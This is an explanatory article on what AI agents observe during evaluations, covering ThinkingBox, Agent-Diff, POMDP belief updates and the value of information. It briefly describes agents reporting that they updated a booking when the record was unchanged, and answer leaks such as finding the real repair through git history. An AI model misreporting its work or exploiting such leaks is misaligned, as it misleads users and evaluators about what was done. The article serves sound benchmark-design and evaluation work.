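# What AI agents are shown in evaluations: partial observability and event-based feedback

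## What does an agent see during an evaluation, and what does the grader see?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in another system and reading what comes back. It may edit files, click through a website or change records in a company's database. To test an agent, researchers build an *environment*, the system that the agent acts on, then give it a task there and score the result. The environment is usually a copy or a simulation, since few companies would let an untested agent deal with real customers.

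The *state* of an environment is everything that is true of it at a given moment, including what every record contains, what a customer wants but has not yet mentioned, and how far the task has progressed. The agent normally sees a small part of the state, piece by piece, mostly in replies to its own actions. The *grader*, the program that scores the agent, can read far more. Researchers use the term *partial observability* when what an agent has seen is not enough to determine the state. Partial observability affects what a score means and what an agent could reasonably have known when it went wrong.

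### A request for a quiet room

One example is ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test bed for agents that do office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consultancy. The team ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, and even the best, Claude Opus 5, completed only 66.5% of its attempts.

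In one of the hotel tasks, a customer writes that they have a booking coming up and would like a quiet room. The agent starts with only that message from the customer, plus the firm's operating manual and a list of tools, which are functions it can call to look up or change records. In the run printed in the paper, the agent is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It searches the firm's documents and finds that such requests are free but that the hotel cannot guarantee them. It then asks for the booking reference and email address, and the customer, played by a second language model, supplies both. The agent makes four lookups, which return a confirmed booking for 7 to 9 October with an empty list in the field `special_requests`, a profile describing a VIP customer who sleeps lightly, the customer's ID in the ticketing system, and an open support ticket about the same request. The agent adds "quiet room" to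 the booking, marks the ticket as solved, and tells the customer that the hotel will do its best.

This run passes. It would have failed had the agent written the same closing message and left the booking alone, which is the case that opens Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. There the agent collects the reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request, while `special_requests` is still empty. Someone reading only the conversation could not tell the two runs apart. (Microsoft's article gives the required entry as "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", which is longer than the entry that passed in the paper. The task seems to have changed between the two descriptions.)

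### How information reaches the agent

An *observation* is what the agent reads at one step, such as the customer's opening message or the reply to a lookup. The *harness* is the code around the model that delivers observations, runs tool calls and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model receives again on its next turn. ThinkingBox's harness places general instructions and the hotel's manual before the customer's request, then appends every later message, tool call and tool result in order. It ends the run when the agent writes a completion marker or after ten follow-up messages from the customer. Everything the agent learns during the task passes through the harness. The evaluation's *information interface* consists of the channels the harness provides, including their format, timing and limits.

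Most of what the agent learns about the booking comes from *action outcomes*, the direct replies to its actions. When the agent changes the booking, the tool returns the updated record, in which `special_requests` now contains "quiet room", and a price difference of 0.00. An outcome can also be an error. In one of the bank tasks, an agent tries to give an employee write access to an administration tool and gets an error message that the employee already has access to that application. The employee had read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. ThinkingBox passes such errors on to the agent instead of silently repairing them.

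The booking record also contains a small *event log*, a running record of notable events. This log is the `modification_history` field, which starts empty and later holds one dated line about the update to the special requests. An event log can cover more than the agent's last action, including things other people did. A *notification* is an event that the harness sends to the agent without the agent requesting it. The quiet-room task has none, because only the agent changes the records and the customer speaks only after the agent has written something. If the hotel cancelled the booking halfway through the task and a message about it appeared in the agent's input, that would be a notification.

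A *reward signal* is a number or verdict that shows the agent how well it is doing. In ThinkingBox, the agent works without one, because the grader computes the score (1.0 for the quiet-room run) after the conversation ends.

The agent cannot fully rely on the customer's answers. The model that plays the customer receives the conversation and a short list of facts it may disclose, but it has no tools and cannot read the firm's records. It is instructed to reply with a fixed phrase of thanks whenever the agent's last message resolves the need and asks nothing, so the agent cannot infer from the thanks whether the booking has changed. The customer's messages can also contain errors. Li and colleagues had two language models audit 19,390 of them, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing a consequential unsupported claim or a contradiction. That figure may be too high, since human reviewers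 confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample.

### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), defines an environment as a POMDP. Apart from small differences in notation, a POMDP has the following parts.

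- S is the set of possible states s. In the quiet-room task a state comprises the firm's records, the customer's private facts, a log that the evaluator keeps for its own use, and whether the run is still going.
- A is the set of actions a. The agent can send the customer a message, call a tool with particular arguments, or end the run.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here it stands for the code behind the tools and the somewhat random behaviour of the simulated customer.
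- Ω is the set of possible observations o, and O(o | s′, a) is the observation function, the probability that the agent reads o once action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward. In ThinkingBox it is zero until the run ends, then 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

The survey adds a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. ThinkingBox has a maximum run length instead. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If every observation were identical to the state, the process would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Some text games come close because they print their full status at every step. On the WebArena benchmark's test websites, however, the agent sees only the open tab or part of a page.

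Now take the turn in which the agent changes the booking. The environment is in a state sₜ in which the list of special requests is empty. The agent has a history of everything it has read and done,

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

and a *policy* π, the rule by which it chooses what to do, which assigns a probability π(a | hₜ) to each possible action. The action that results, aₜ, is the call that sets the special requests to "quiet room". The tool's code writes the entry into the database, and the state moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ as T prescribes. The tool then returns the updated booking, which is the observation oₜ₊₁. The harness appends aₜ and oₜ₊₁ to the history, and the next turn starts from hₜ₊₁.

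The policy takes the whole history as its input because the latest observation may not contain everything the agent needs. In the quiet-room run, the agent updates the support ticket with the customer's ID from one lookup and the check-in date from another. It also cites the rule that room preferences carry no guarantee, which it found in the firm's documents before it knew the booking reference. No single observation contains all of this. If the agent could observe the full state, the current state would be enough and the policy could be π(a | s). Because it can't, it must work from the history hₜ, from which it can at best form a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states given what it has seen.

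In the printed run, actions and observations do not strictly alternate, because the agent sent the booking change and the ticket update together, before either reply had arrived. When it wrote in the ticket that it had added the request, nothing had yet confirmed this, though it turned out to be true.

Authors differ on whether the history includes rewards. The survey's definition includes a reward after every action, as is usual in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from these numerical scores. The ThinkingBox history has only observations and actions. Similarly, the agent in *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026), a design for agents under partial observability, can observe neither the state nor the reward function while it works.

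### Grading by what has changed

Anthropic's guidance on agent evaluations distinguishes the *transcript*, the complete record of a run, from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader can check the outcome, which is whether the database contains a reservation.

A strict way to check the outcome is to compare the state before the run with the state after it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on local copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent writes short scripts that send requests to a service. The paper treats the service as a function f(r, s) = (s′, o), which takes a request r and the current state s and returns a new state s′ and an output o. The agent sees only r and o. The grader copies every table of records immediately before and after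 the run and sorts the differences into rows added, rows deleted, and rows with the same identifier but changed content.

One of the Box tasks has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent must delete the misfiled copy and, if the other mentions Argentina, tag it "Latin_America". The grader looks for the deletion among the deleted rows and for the tag among the modified ones. It then applies what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant, which requires every change to match the task's list of expected changes or fall in a field that the task's designers have marked as irrelevant, such as a time stamp. A single unexplained change sets the score for the whole task to zero, so an agent that meets eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated record gets 0 out of 10.

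In the hotel example, the comparison should show two changed rows, the booking and the ticket, and no others. ThinkingBox uses a similar method. Its grader reduces the final database to a short fingerprint (a hash), compares it with that of the expected database, and reports which fields differ. A run that created a second ticket for the same request would fail. The ThinkingBox team found extra effects of this kind in 43% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had made at least one state-changing call and ended the conversation cleanly, so a grader that checked only for these two things would have counted those runs as complete.

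Neither system prescribes the order of the agent's steps. The agent may look up the ticket before the booking, or repeat a lookup that failed. ThinkingBox requires each task to have one correct final state, and leaves out tasks with several defensible resolutions. Agent-Diff lists conditions that the changes must meet, so details such as the wording of a message can vary more.

State comparison does not check what the agent tells people. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, an agent that makes the right change and then misreports it to the customer still passes. In the other 30, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's closing message. For example, the question in the quiet-room test that Microsoft prints is whether the response says that the preference is subject to availability.

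The agent's view and the grader's view are separate by design. In ThinkingBox, both go through one intermediary program, which gives the agent the tools permitted for the task and reserves three hidden tools for the harness to load the starting records, collect the effects at the end and shut the session down. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, a documentation page for using the system through a common interface, lists what stays inside the environment: the customer's private facts, the starting state, the source code of the checks, the recorded effects and the grading internals. The model can discover tools, call them and write messages. An agent that could read the expected end state would only have to copy it, though benchmark designers also have other reasons for withholding it.

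### Hidden state, hidden rules, hidden goal

In a partially observable task, the agent cannot see all of the state s. It may or may not know the transition function T or the reward R. Classical planning theory often assumes that the decision-maker knows both T and R. An agent under evaluation may lack all three kinds of knowledge, and each gap requires a different remedy.

The contents of `special_requests` are *hidden state* until the agent first looks them up. The agent can learn them with a query, and it can learn the booking reference by asking the customer.

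When the *rules* are hidden, the agent does not know what its actions will do. ThinkingBox describes its tools to the agent but does not show the code behind them, so an agent may learn from an error message that one operation has to come before another. Agent-Diff compared prompts that revealed different amounts about the rules. One contained little more than a service's name and address, so the agent had to discover the available operations by trying them. Another also included the service's documentation, which raised the share of tasks passed by an average of 7 percentage points across nine models. On Box, the benefit was concentrated in operations that the company introduced in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Scores rose by 19 points on tasks with these operations, compared with 3.4 points on the other Box tasks. The training data evidently covered many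 of the older rules, so a prompt without documentation hides less from the models than it appears to.

The *goal* is hidden when the agent does not know exactly what counts as success. The hotel customer never mentions a support ticket, but the run fails unless the ticket ends up solved with the right resolution code. The agent has to work this out from the manual. ThinkingBox's reviewers checked that every task has a well-defined resolution given the manual, the tools and the starting records, so in principle the agent can work out what it needs to do, though it does not always manage to. In one of the shop tasks, a customer asks for an update on a ticket, which turns out to concern a parcel marked as delivered that never arrived. The agent finds the ticket and reports its status accurately, and the customer says thanks. The run still fails because the shop's rules also required the agent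 to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated.

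## Why do benchmarks send events and action outcomes instead of the full state?

Hiding the expected end state from the agent, as ThinkingBox does, is easy to justify. The reasons for hiding the current state are less obvious, since the hotel's records are already in a database and the harness could print the relevant ones next to the customer's first message. Benchmark designers have four main reasons: the state may be too large to show, deployed agents do not receive it, finding things out is part of the skill being tested, and the state may contain the answer. The strength of each reason depends on the benchmark, and hiding answers can make a test less like deployment.

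### Early game environments

Researchers had to decide what to reveal to agents long before language model agents existed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected learning programs to Atari 2600 games. By default, the agent observed one screen image of 160 by 210 pixels. It could instead read the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes but records nearly all of the game's current state. Each game therefore had two observation functions, and the experimenter chose one. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) later added a third by turning the same 128 bytes into sentences for language models, for instance that Ms. Pac-Man is at position (72, 72), facing right, with two lives left.

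Text adventures, in which a player types commands and reads a few lines in reply, normally describe only the current room and what the player carries. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) generates each such game from a list of logical facts, so it can also reveal any of those facts to the agent. An ordinary observation might mention a blue chest, and with extra information switched on, the agent also learns that the chest is locked and contains a red apple. Other options are a list of the commands that would currently work, a number showing whether the last command brought the player closer to winning, and a complete list of commands that guarantees a win.

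Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, asked researchers to declare this kind of help. Their environment, Jericho, runs text adventures written for people, such as *Zork*, and offers five optional "handicaps":

- a fixed random seed, so that the game always unfolds in the same way;
- saving and reloading;
- the game's own vocabulary and command patterns;
- the object tree, the internal record of where everything is;
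- a check of which commands would change the state.

The last of these removes a large part of the difficulty. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Saving and reloading also affects what an agent observes. DRRN, one of the team's agents, issued "look" and "inventory" and then restored the game, so it could inspect its surroundings without using up a turn. DRRN earned 10.7% of the available points on average, and NAIL, an agent with no handicaps, earned 4.9%. The handicaps do not explain all of that gap, since DRRN had also trained on each game, while NAIL played each one only once.

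Five years later, the Jericho prompt in *AgentBoard* (2024), an evaluation suite for language model agents, included "check valid actions" as an ordinary command. So two Jericho scores can come from quite different tasks, depending on what the agent was allowed to see.

### Size

An Atari game's state is small enough to show, since the screen image takes about 230 times as many bits as the memory. Yet the agent that read the memory did not outperform the agents that read the screen. It scored 44 at *Boxing*, where the best screen-based agent scored 16, but only 304 at *Zaxxon*, where the best screen-based agent scored 3,365. This surprised Bellemare and colleagues, who attribute it to structure in the image that is hard to recover from the memory bits. These were simple learning programs, and current models might do better with the memory, but a short, nearly complete description of the state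 can be less useful than a long, partial one.

A complete view doesn't necessarily make a task easy, either. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) is a benchmark of small games that prints each scene as a compact block of characters, and the language models of the time still made frequent spatial and logical errors.

Size matters more for a large code repository, a website or a company's full records, but the part relevant to one task is often small. The quiet-room request involves one booking, one customer profile, one support ticket and a few paragraphs of the manual, which would all fit on a page. A harness could show the agent that page, but the designer would then have done part of the agent's job of working out what to look up.

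### Finding things out as a skill

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much gathering missing information matters. In their 43 planning tasks, the agent receives a request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows further facts that the agent can learn only by asking. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list an 11:40 deadline for vehicle 1 to return to the depot, but the operator knows that today's deadline is 10:00. In a comparison condition, the agent receives all such facts at the start and only has to make the plan.

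When the four models had to ask for facts, they produced first plans that could not work on 58 to 98% of tasks. When they were given all the facts, the range was 5 to 28%. Tang and colleagues also score each plan by its loss, which is 0 for an optimal plan and 1 for an impossible one. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.60 when it had to ask and 0.03 when it did not. On the easy and medium tasks, all four models planned almost perfectly from complete information, so a benchmark that showed the full state would have revealed almost no errors.

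Some missing facts make no difference to the best plan, and the team calculated which ones do. Take a hidden fact h, and let θ₀ be the planning problem without it and θ₁ the problem with it. If ℓ(x; θ) is the loss of plan x in problem θ, the *regret* of not knowing h is

Δ(h) = minₓ max{ ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁) }.

The formula takes the worse of each plan's two possible losses, then finds the plan with the smallest such loss. If one plan is optimal in both cases, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking. In a task about blending candy, the records have the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting either price lowers the achievable profit, but only the maltose correction changes the best blend. For an agent that knows everything else, the regret is 0 for the syrup price and 0.093 for the maltose price.

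Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact of the same form that doesn't matter, such as a new return time for vehicle 2. The three models that regularly asked questions were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than the twins, learning 39 to 52% of the former and 32 to 41% of the latter before submitting a first plan.

Asking is harder in this test than it would often be in practice, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. A general question about other constraints gets no useful answer, whereas a real dispatcher might well mention the early return. The gap may therefore be smaller with a helpful colleague. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that finding the facts and planning with them are separate abilities, and that showing the agent the full state would not test the first.

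*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to 122 text games, including games from TextWorld and Jericho. It criticises benchmarks that give agents important information they would otherwise have to discover. Its prompt asks the agent to aim for the highest score and reply with a single short phrase each turn, and suggests the "help" command when the agent is stuck. No model tested reached an average score of 15% on the Jericho games, although the TextWorld games were nearly solved.

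### Answers in the state

TextWorld's list of winning commands is an obvious case of an answer stored with the state, but other leaks can be harder to notice. SWE-Bench-Pro is a set of software repair tasks based on real projects, and each task starts from a copy of the code from before the repair. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that the public copies can still contain the project's later history. An agent could then find the actual repair with an ordinary command such as `git log`, which lists past changes.

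Hiding a repository's later history is justified because it could leak the answer, but that reason doesn't extend to the rest of the repository. Similarly, an agent that learns the blue chest is locked still has to find the key. In a game like *Battleship*, however, the hidden positions of the enemy's ships are the answer, so revealing them would remove the challenge.

Whether something is a leak also depends on what the designer means to test. The rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates leaks from 0 to 3 and covers answers in prompts, tool descriptions and code comments, as well as unintended web searches. It defines a leak as information the agent should have derived, computed or recalled on its own. By that definition, the early return of vehicle 1 is a leak in a test of asking questions but ordinary input in a test of planning.

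### What deployed agents can see

An agent working on a company's systems rarely sees everything, so an evaluation that shows everything would be unrealistic. Hiding things that a deployed agent would have is also unrealistic. The coding evaluation in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocks web access and the commands `git log` and `git show` because they might expose the repair. Where it cannot disable the commands, it marks any successful run that used them as failed. The paper acknowledges that some task descriptions contain links and images that the agent can no longer open. A programmer would normally have the web and the project's history, so blocking them makes the test less like the job.

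Benchmarks can sometimes avoid the conflict. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a cleaned copy of each project that keeps the history up to the starting point and deletes only what came later. The agent can then use the history as a programmer would, without seeing later changes.

Deployed agents see only part of the state, but evaluation designers still have to decide which part to show and how much explanation to include. A game designed to resemble deployment shows how much freedom they have in these choices.

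### A grid game with an event log

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a game in which an agent moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and opens a door. At each step, the agent sees the 5×5 cells centred on itself, some of which may be shown incorrectly. Some cells are "latent" and become ordinary cells only when the agent spends energy to measure them. Others contain rule tiles. If the agent interacts with a rule tile when its energy is high, the tile becomes a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise, the tile becomes empty. The prompt mentions these possible results but does not explain when each occurs.

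The game also changes as the agent plays. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent is teleported every 50, hazards can spread, and after 100 steps the agent's own actions may become less reliable or more expensive. Besides the window, the agent sees the goal, its available and recent actions, the step number, its energy, its keys and a running score. It also receives an event log with four kinds of information:

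- the step number, the chosen action and a 3×3 view of the surroundings;
- whether the action succeeded, for example "MOVE_E succeeded" or "MOVE failed (slip)";
- immediate gains and losses, such as energy collected or a penalty from a hazard;
- notable events in the environment, such as "ENV SHIFT".

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give two purposes for the log. The first is to resemble deployment, where agents have to interpret telemetry (automatic reports from a running system) and tool replies instead of observing the state. The second is to show good and bad outcomes without reducing the task to a single numerical reward. The log does give separate reasons for gains and losses, but the same observation includes the running score, so the agent also has a single number to follow.

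The main experiment tested five models on 50 randomly generated games at each of three grid sizes, with all the disturbances switched on. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the models won between 22% and 50% of their games, and Qwen3 won almost none. All the models did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, although GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better on 10×10 than on 8×8. With 50 games, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so most differences between the four leading models could be due to chance. Stronger models have appeared since the paper came out in February 2026.

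A 50% success rate is hard to judge because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report no result for a human player or for a program that knows the rules. The default map contains only two of the three keys the agent needs, so the third has to come from one of two rule tiles or from a latent cell. In a game with no latent cells, each rule tile yields a key with probability 0.5 at best, so even a perfect player would find the third key at most 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Some of the losses may therefore have been unavoidable.

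### How realistic is the log?

Like feedback in deployment, the log is a stream of text about events and action outcomes, but its content is more helpful than much real feedback. If the agent tries to enter a cell that looks empty and does not move, it may have slipped, or it may have mistaken a wall for an empty cell. When the log contains the word "slip", the agent knows which happened and has reason to try again. Similarly, an entry about an environment shift means the agent does not have to notice for itself that its actions have begun to work differently.

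Real systems vary in how much they explain. In ThinkingBox's bank task, the agent received an error message that the employee already had access, which pointed to the cause. In World of Workflows, a simulated company system described in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a tool may report only that an operation succeeded while hidden business rules change other records. Other test environments explain even less. Cui and colleagues note that ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, returns "Nothing happens" for every kind of mistake. Its original version also had images, which made up for the missing explanation.

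People also often leave out the cause of a failure. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model with simple instructions for the same role left out that fact in only 7% of its replies. An agent that learns why each attempt failed has an easier task than many deployed agents would have.

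It is unknown whether the log helped the models in the grid game, because none of the reported tests removed it. In further tests, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off all the disturbances and then varied one at a time: observation noise, the share of latent cells, the spread of hazards or the frequency of teleports. A direct test would compare the same games with the full log, with no log, and with a log that records a failed move but omits the word "slip".

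The tests they did run used only five games per setting, so one game changes a success rate by 20 points. If a model wins three out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95%. Some models appeared to do better with moderate noise or more latent cells, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that greater uncertainty led these models to investigate more. GPT-5 mini did take more measurements as the share of latent cells rose. But the improvement with more latent cells may have a simpler explanation. Latent cells can turn into keys or rule tiles, so having more of them gives a model more chances to find the missing third key.

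### Partial observability in name only

An agent that cannot determine the full state may still see everything it needs to choose the best action. The environment is then formally partially observable, but the missing information adds no difficulty, and its regret is zero in the terms of Tang and colleagues.

Several benchmarks are open to this objection. *RMBench* (2026) classifies robot tasks by how many past observations an agent must remember to act well. For most existing object-handling tasks, that number is zero because the current view determines the best action. *POPGym* (2023) reports that agents without memory did about as well as agents with memory on certain navigation benchmarks. In some mazes, an agent can eventually reach every part by following the wall. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for language model agents still use small,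 closed worlds and short tasks that require little memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an agent that returns nothing passes a task that was supposed to require looking up information and interpreting ticket rules.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes running similar agents with more and less information about the state, keeping everything else as equal as possible, and comparing their scores. In *Battleship*, the agent can see only whether its last shot hit, a record of all its shots, or the ships themselves. Scores with the record show how well an agent could do with perfect memory, and scores with the ships visible give an upper limit that a player who cannot see the ships may never reach. If scores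 do not improve with more information, either the hidden information was not the main difficulty or something else held the agents back. Tao and colleagues found such cases among simulated walking robots. Agents with memory that saw only part of the state often did better than agents without memory that saw all of it, so the type of learning program mattered more than the missing information.

The planning tasks of Tang and colleagues pass this test, since first plans improved greatly when the agents received the missing facts. The grid game has no comparable result because no reported experiment showed the agent the whole map, but the size of the window gives some indication. The outer cells of a 6×6 grid are all walls, which leaves a 4×4 interior. The 5×5 window covers all of it from any of the four central cells. On a 10×10 grid, the window covers at most 25 of the 64 interior cells. Even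 on the smallest grid, no model won more than half of its games, so the narrow window can hardly be the main cause of those losses. They more likely came from the hidden rules, misread cells, changing conditions, poor decisions or the missing third key.

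## What can be inferred from partial observations, and what cannot?

An agent that sees only part of the state can often infer some of the rest if it knows roughly how the environment behaves. How much it can infer depends on what it observes, and some gaps remain however well it reasons.

In an invented example, an agent changes one field in a customer record. The company's software has a background rule, similar to the hidden business rules in World of Workflows, that restores the old value with probability 0.2. The tool returns "success" either way. If the rule undoes the change and nobody notices, the company loses 20. The agent can apply a remedy at a cost of 2, such as asking an administrator to lock the new value. The remedy always works, and it does no harm if the change survived. The agent can also read the record back at a cost of 1.

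### Updating a belief

A belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes o. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive the new belief from basic probability theory:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum runs the old belief through the transition function to predict the probability of each new state before the agent reads o. The factor O(o | s′, a) then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which o was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

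In the example there are two states, "old" and "new", according to which value the record holds. Before the change the agent is sure of "old". The prediction step gives "old" a probability of 0.2 and "new" a probability of 0.8. The reply "success" has probability 1 in both states, so the correction is

b′(old) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and the belief stays where it was. If the tool replied "success" after only half of the reversals, the same reply would be mildly reassuring, and the belief would fall to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

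The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) mention in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally omitted it. Here, that mistake would leave the agent certain that the record still held its old value, as if it had never made the change.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The expected reward of an action and the probability of each next observation also depend on the past only through the belief. Two agents with different histories but the same belief can therefore expect the same rewards from any plan, and an optimal policy can take the form π(a | b) instead of π(a | hₜ). Statisticians call such a summary of the history a *sufficient statistic*. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011)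 defines a sufficient summary as one that the agent can update step by step and that gives every state the same probability as the full history. It credits the use of beliefs for this purpose to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

Suppose a read-back is right 90% of the time. One agent has seen only the "success" reply. Another has also read the record twice and got "old" once and "new" once. Those two readings are equally likely whichever value the record holds, so they cancel out, and both agents have a belief of 0.2. They should do the same thing next, even though their transcripts differ.

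Knowing only the most likely state is not enough to choose the right action. "New" is the most likely state whether its probability is 0.8 or 0.97, but if the agent can only buy the remedy or not buy it, then at these costs it should buy at 0.8 and not at 0.97.

Sufficiency also requires T and O to be correct. An agent that does not know how often the rule acts can learn about that rate from past reversals, so its belief must cover the possible reversal rates as well as the contents of the record.

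Language models act on the text of the history and do not carry an explicit distribution from step to step. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories that imply the same belief can lead a model to different actions just because they are worded differently. They had a separate program update the belief and show it to the model instead of the log, and they report higher scores and more consistent decisions on two test problems. But the program needs T and O in advance, and an agent in a test like ThinkingBox gets neither. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate a model's own unstated beliefs are.

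### When is it worth looking?

In a POMDP, reading the record back is an action that incurs a loss and returns an informative observation. If p is the probability the agent assigns to the record still holding its old value, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20p, which is 4 here because p is 0.2. Applying the remedy immediately always has a loss of 2, so it is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.1.

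With an exact read-back, the agent loses 1 for the reading and another 2 if it finds the old value, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

A read-back that is right 90% of the time takes more working. It returns "old" with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

After that reading the belief is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so the agent applies the remedy. The read-back returns "new" with probability 0.74. The belief is then 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, and the agent leaves the record alone. In 2% of all cases the rule has undone the change and the reading misses it. The expected cost is therefore

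1 + 0.26 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 1 + 0.52 + 0.40 = 1.92.

| Plan | Expected cost at belief p | Cost at p = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore the risk | 20p | 4 |
| Always apply the remedy | 2 | 2 |
| Exact read-back, then remedy if needed | 1 + 2p | 1.4 |
| 90% read-back, then remedy if it returns "old" | 1.2 + 3.6p | 1.92 |

The *value of information* is how much a reading lowers the expected cost, not counting the cost of the reading itself. The exact reading lowers the expected cost from 2 to 0.4, a value of 1.6, and the 90% reading lowers it from 2 to 0.92, a value of 1.08. Both values exceed the reading's cost of 1, though the second does so only slightly. If the read-back were right less than about 88% of the time, the agent would do better to skip it and apply the remedy.

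A second 90% reading would not be worth taking. If the first returned "new", a second would save about 0.24 on average but cost 1. If the first returned "old", a second could not change what the agent does, because even a "new" would only bring the belief back to 0.2, which still calls for the remedy. Learning the syrup price in the candy-blending task of Tang and colleagues has no value for the same reason.

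Each cost in the table is a straight line in p, and the best plan is the one whose line is lowest at the given p. An exact read-back is best for p between about 0.06 and 0.5. If the rule undid most changes, the agent should apply the remedy without looking, and if it almost never did, the agent should move on. Penalizing an agent for every unverified change presupposes that checking is always worthwhile. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the same geometry holds for any finite number of steps, with one line or flat surface for each conditional plan. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) illustrates the same trade-off with machine maintenance.

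### Ambiguity that goes away

Some observations leave the agent unsure only for a while. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of the identical cells, with probability 1/3 for each. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise moves it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays in place. After two such moves without seeing the goal, the agent assigns a probability of 0.74 to being in the easternmost cell. Although every observation looked the same, the agent learned from not reaching the goal, because a move east from the second cell would probably have reached it.

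In another of their examples, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. The agent may listen first, with a penalty of 1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which raises its belief that the tiger is there to 0.97. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, so it has to listen more but can still become nearly certain where the tiger is.

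This works because the errors in each listen are independent. If a read-back came from an outdated copy of the database, ten readings would all return the same wrong value and provide no more evidence than one.

### States that no agent can tell apart

Without the read-back, the agent can still call the update tool, but the tool replies "success" whatever the record contains, so the agent's belief stays at 0.2 no matter what it does.

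More generally, let s and s′ be two possible states, and suppose that every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of every sequence of observations from s as from s′. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | data) / P(s′ | data) = [b(s) / b(s′)] × [P(data | s) / P(data | s′)].

The last factor is always 1, so the odds stay at their starting value however many observations the agent makes. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it applies however capable the agent is. It does require the observations to match for *every* sequence of actions. The plain cells of the corridor don't meet this condition, because the agent can tell them apart by moving, even though they give the same observation at first.

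Ability still matters a little. A model that has learned from training how often such software reverses changes will start with a better belief than one that treats every "success" as true. The first will apply the remedy and lose 2, while the second will lose 4. Neither can reduce its loss to the 1.4 that an exact read-back would allow.

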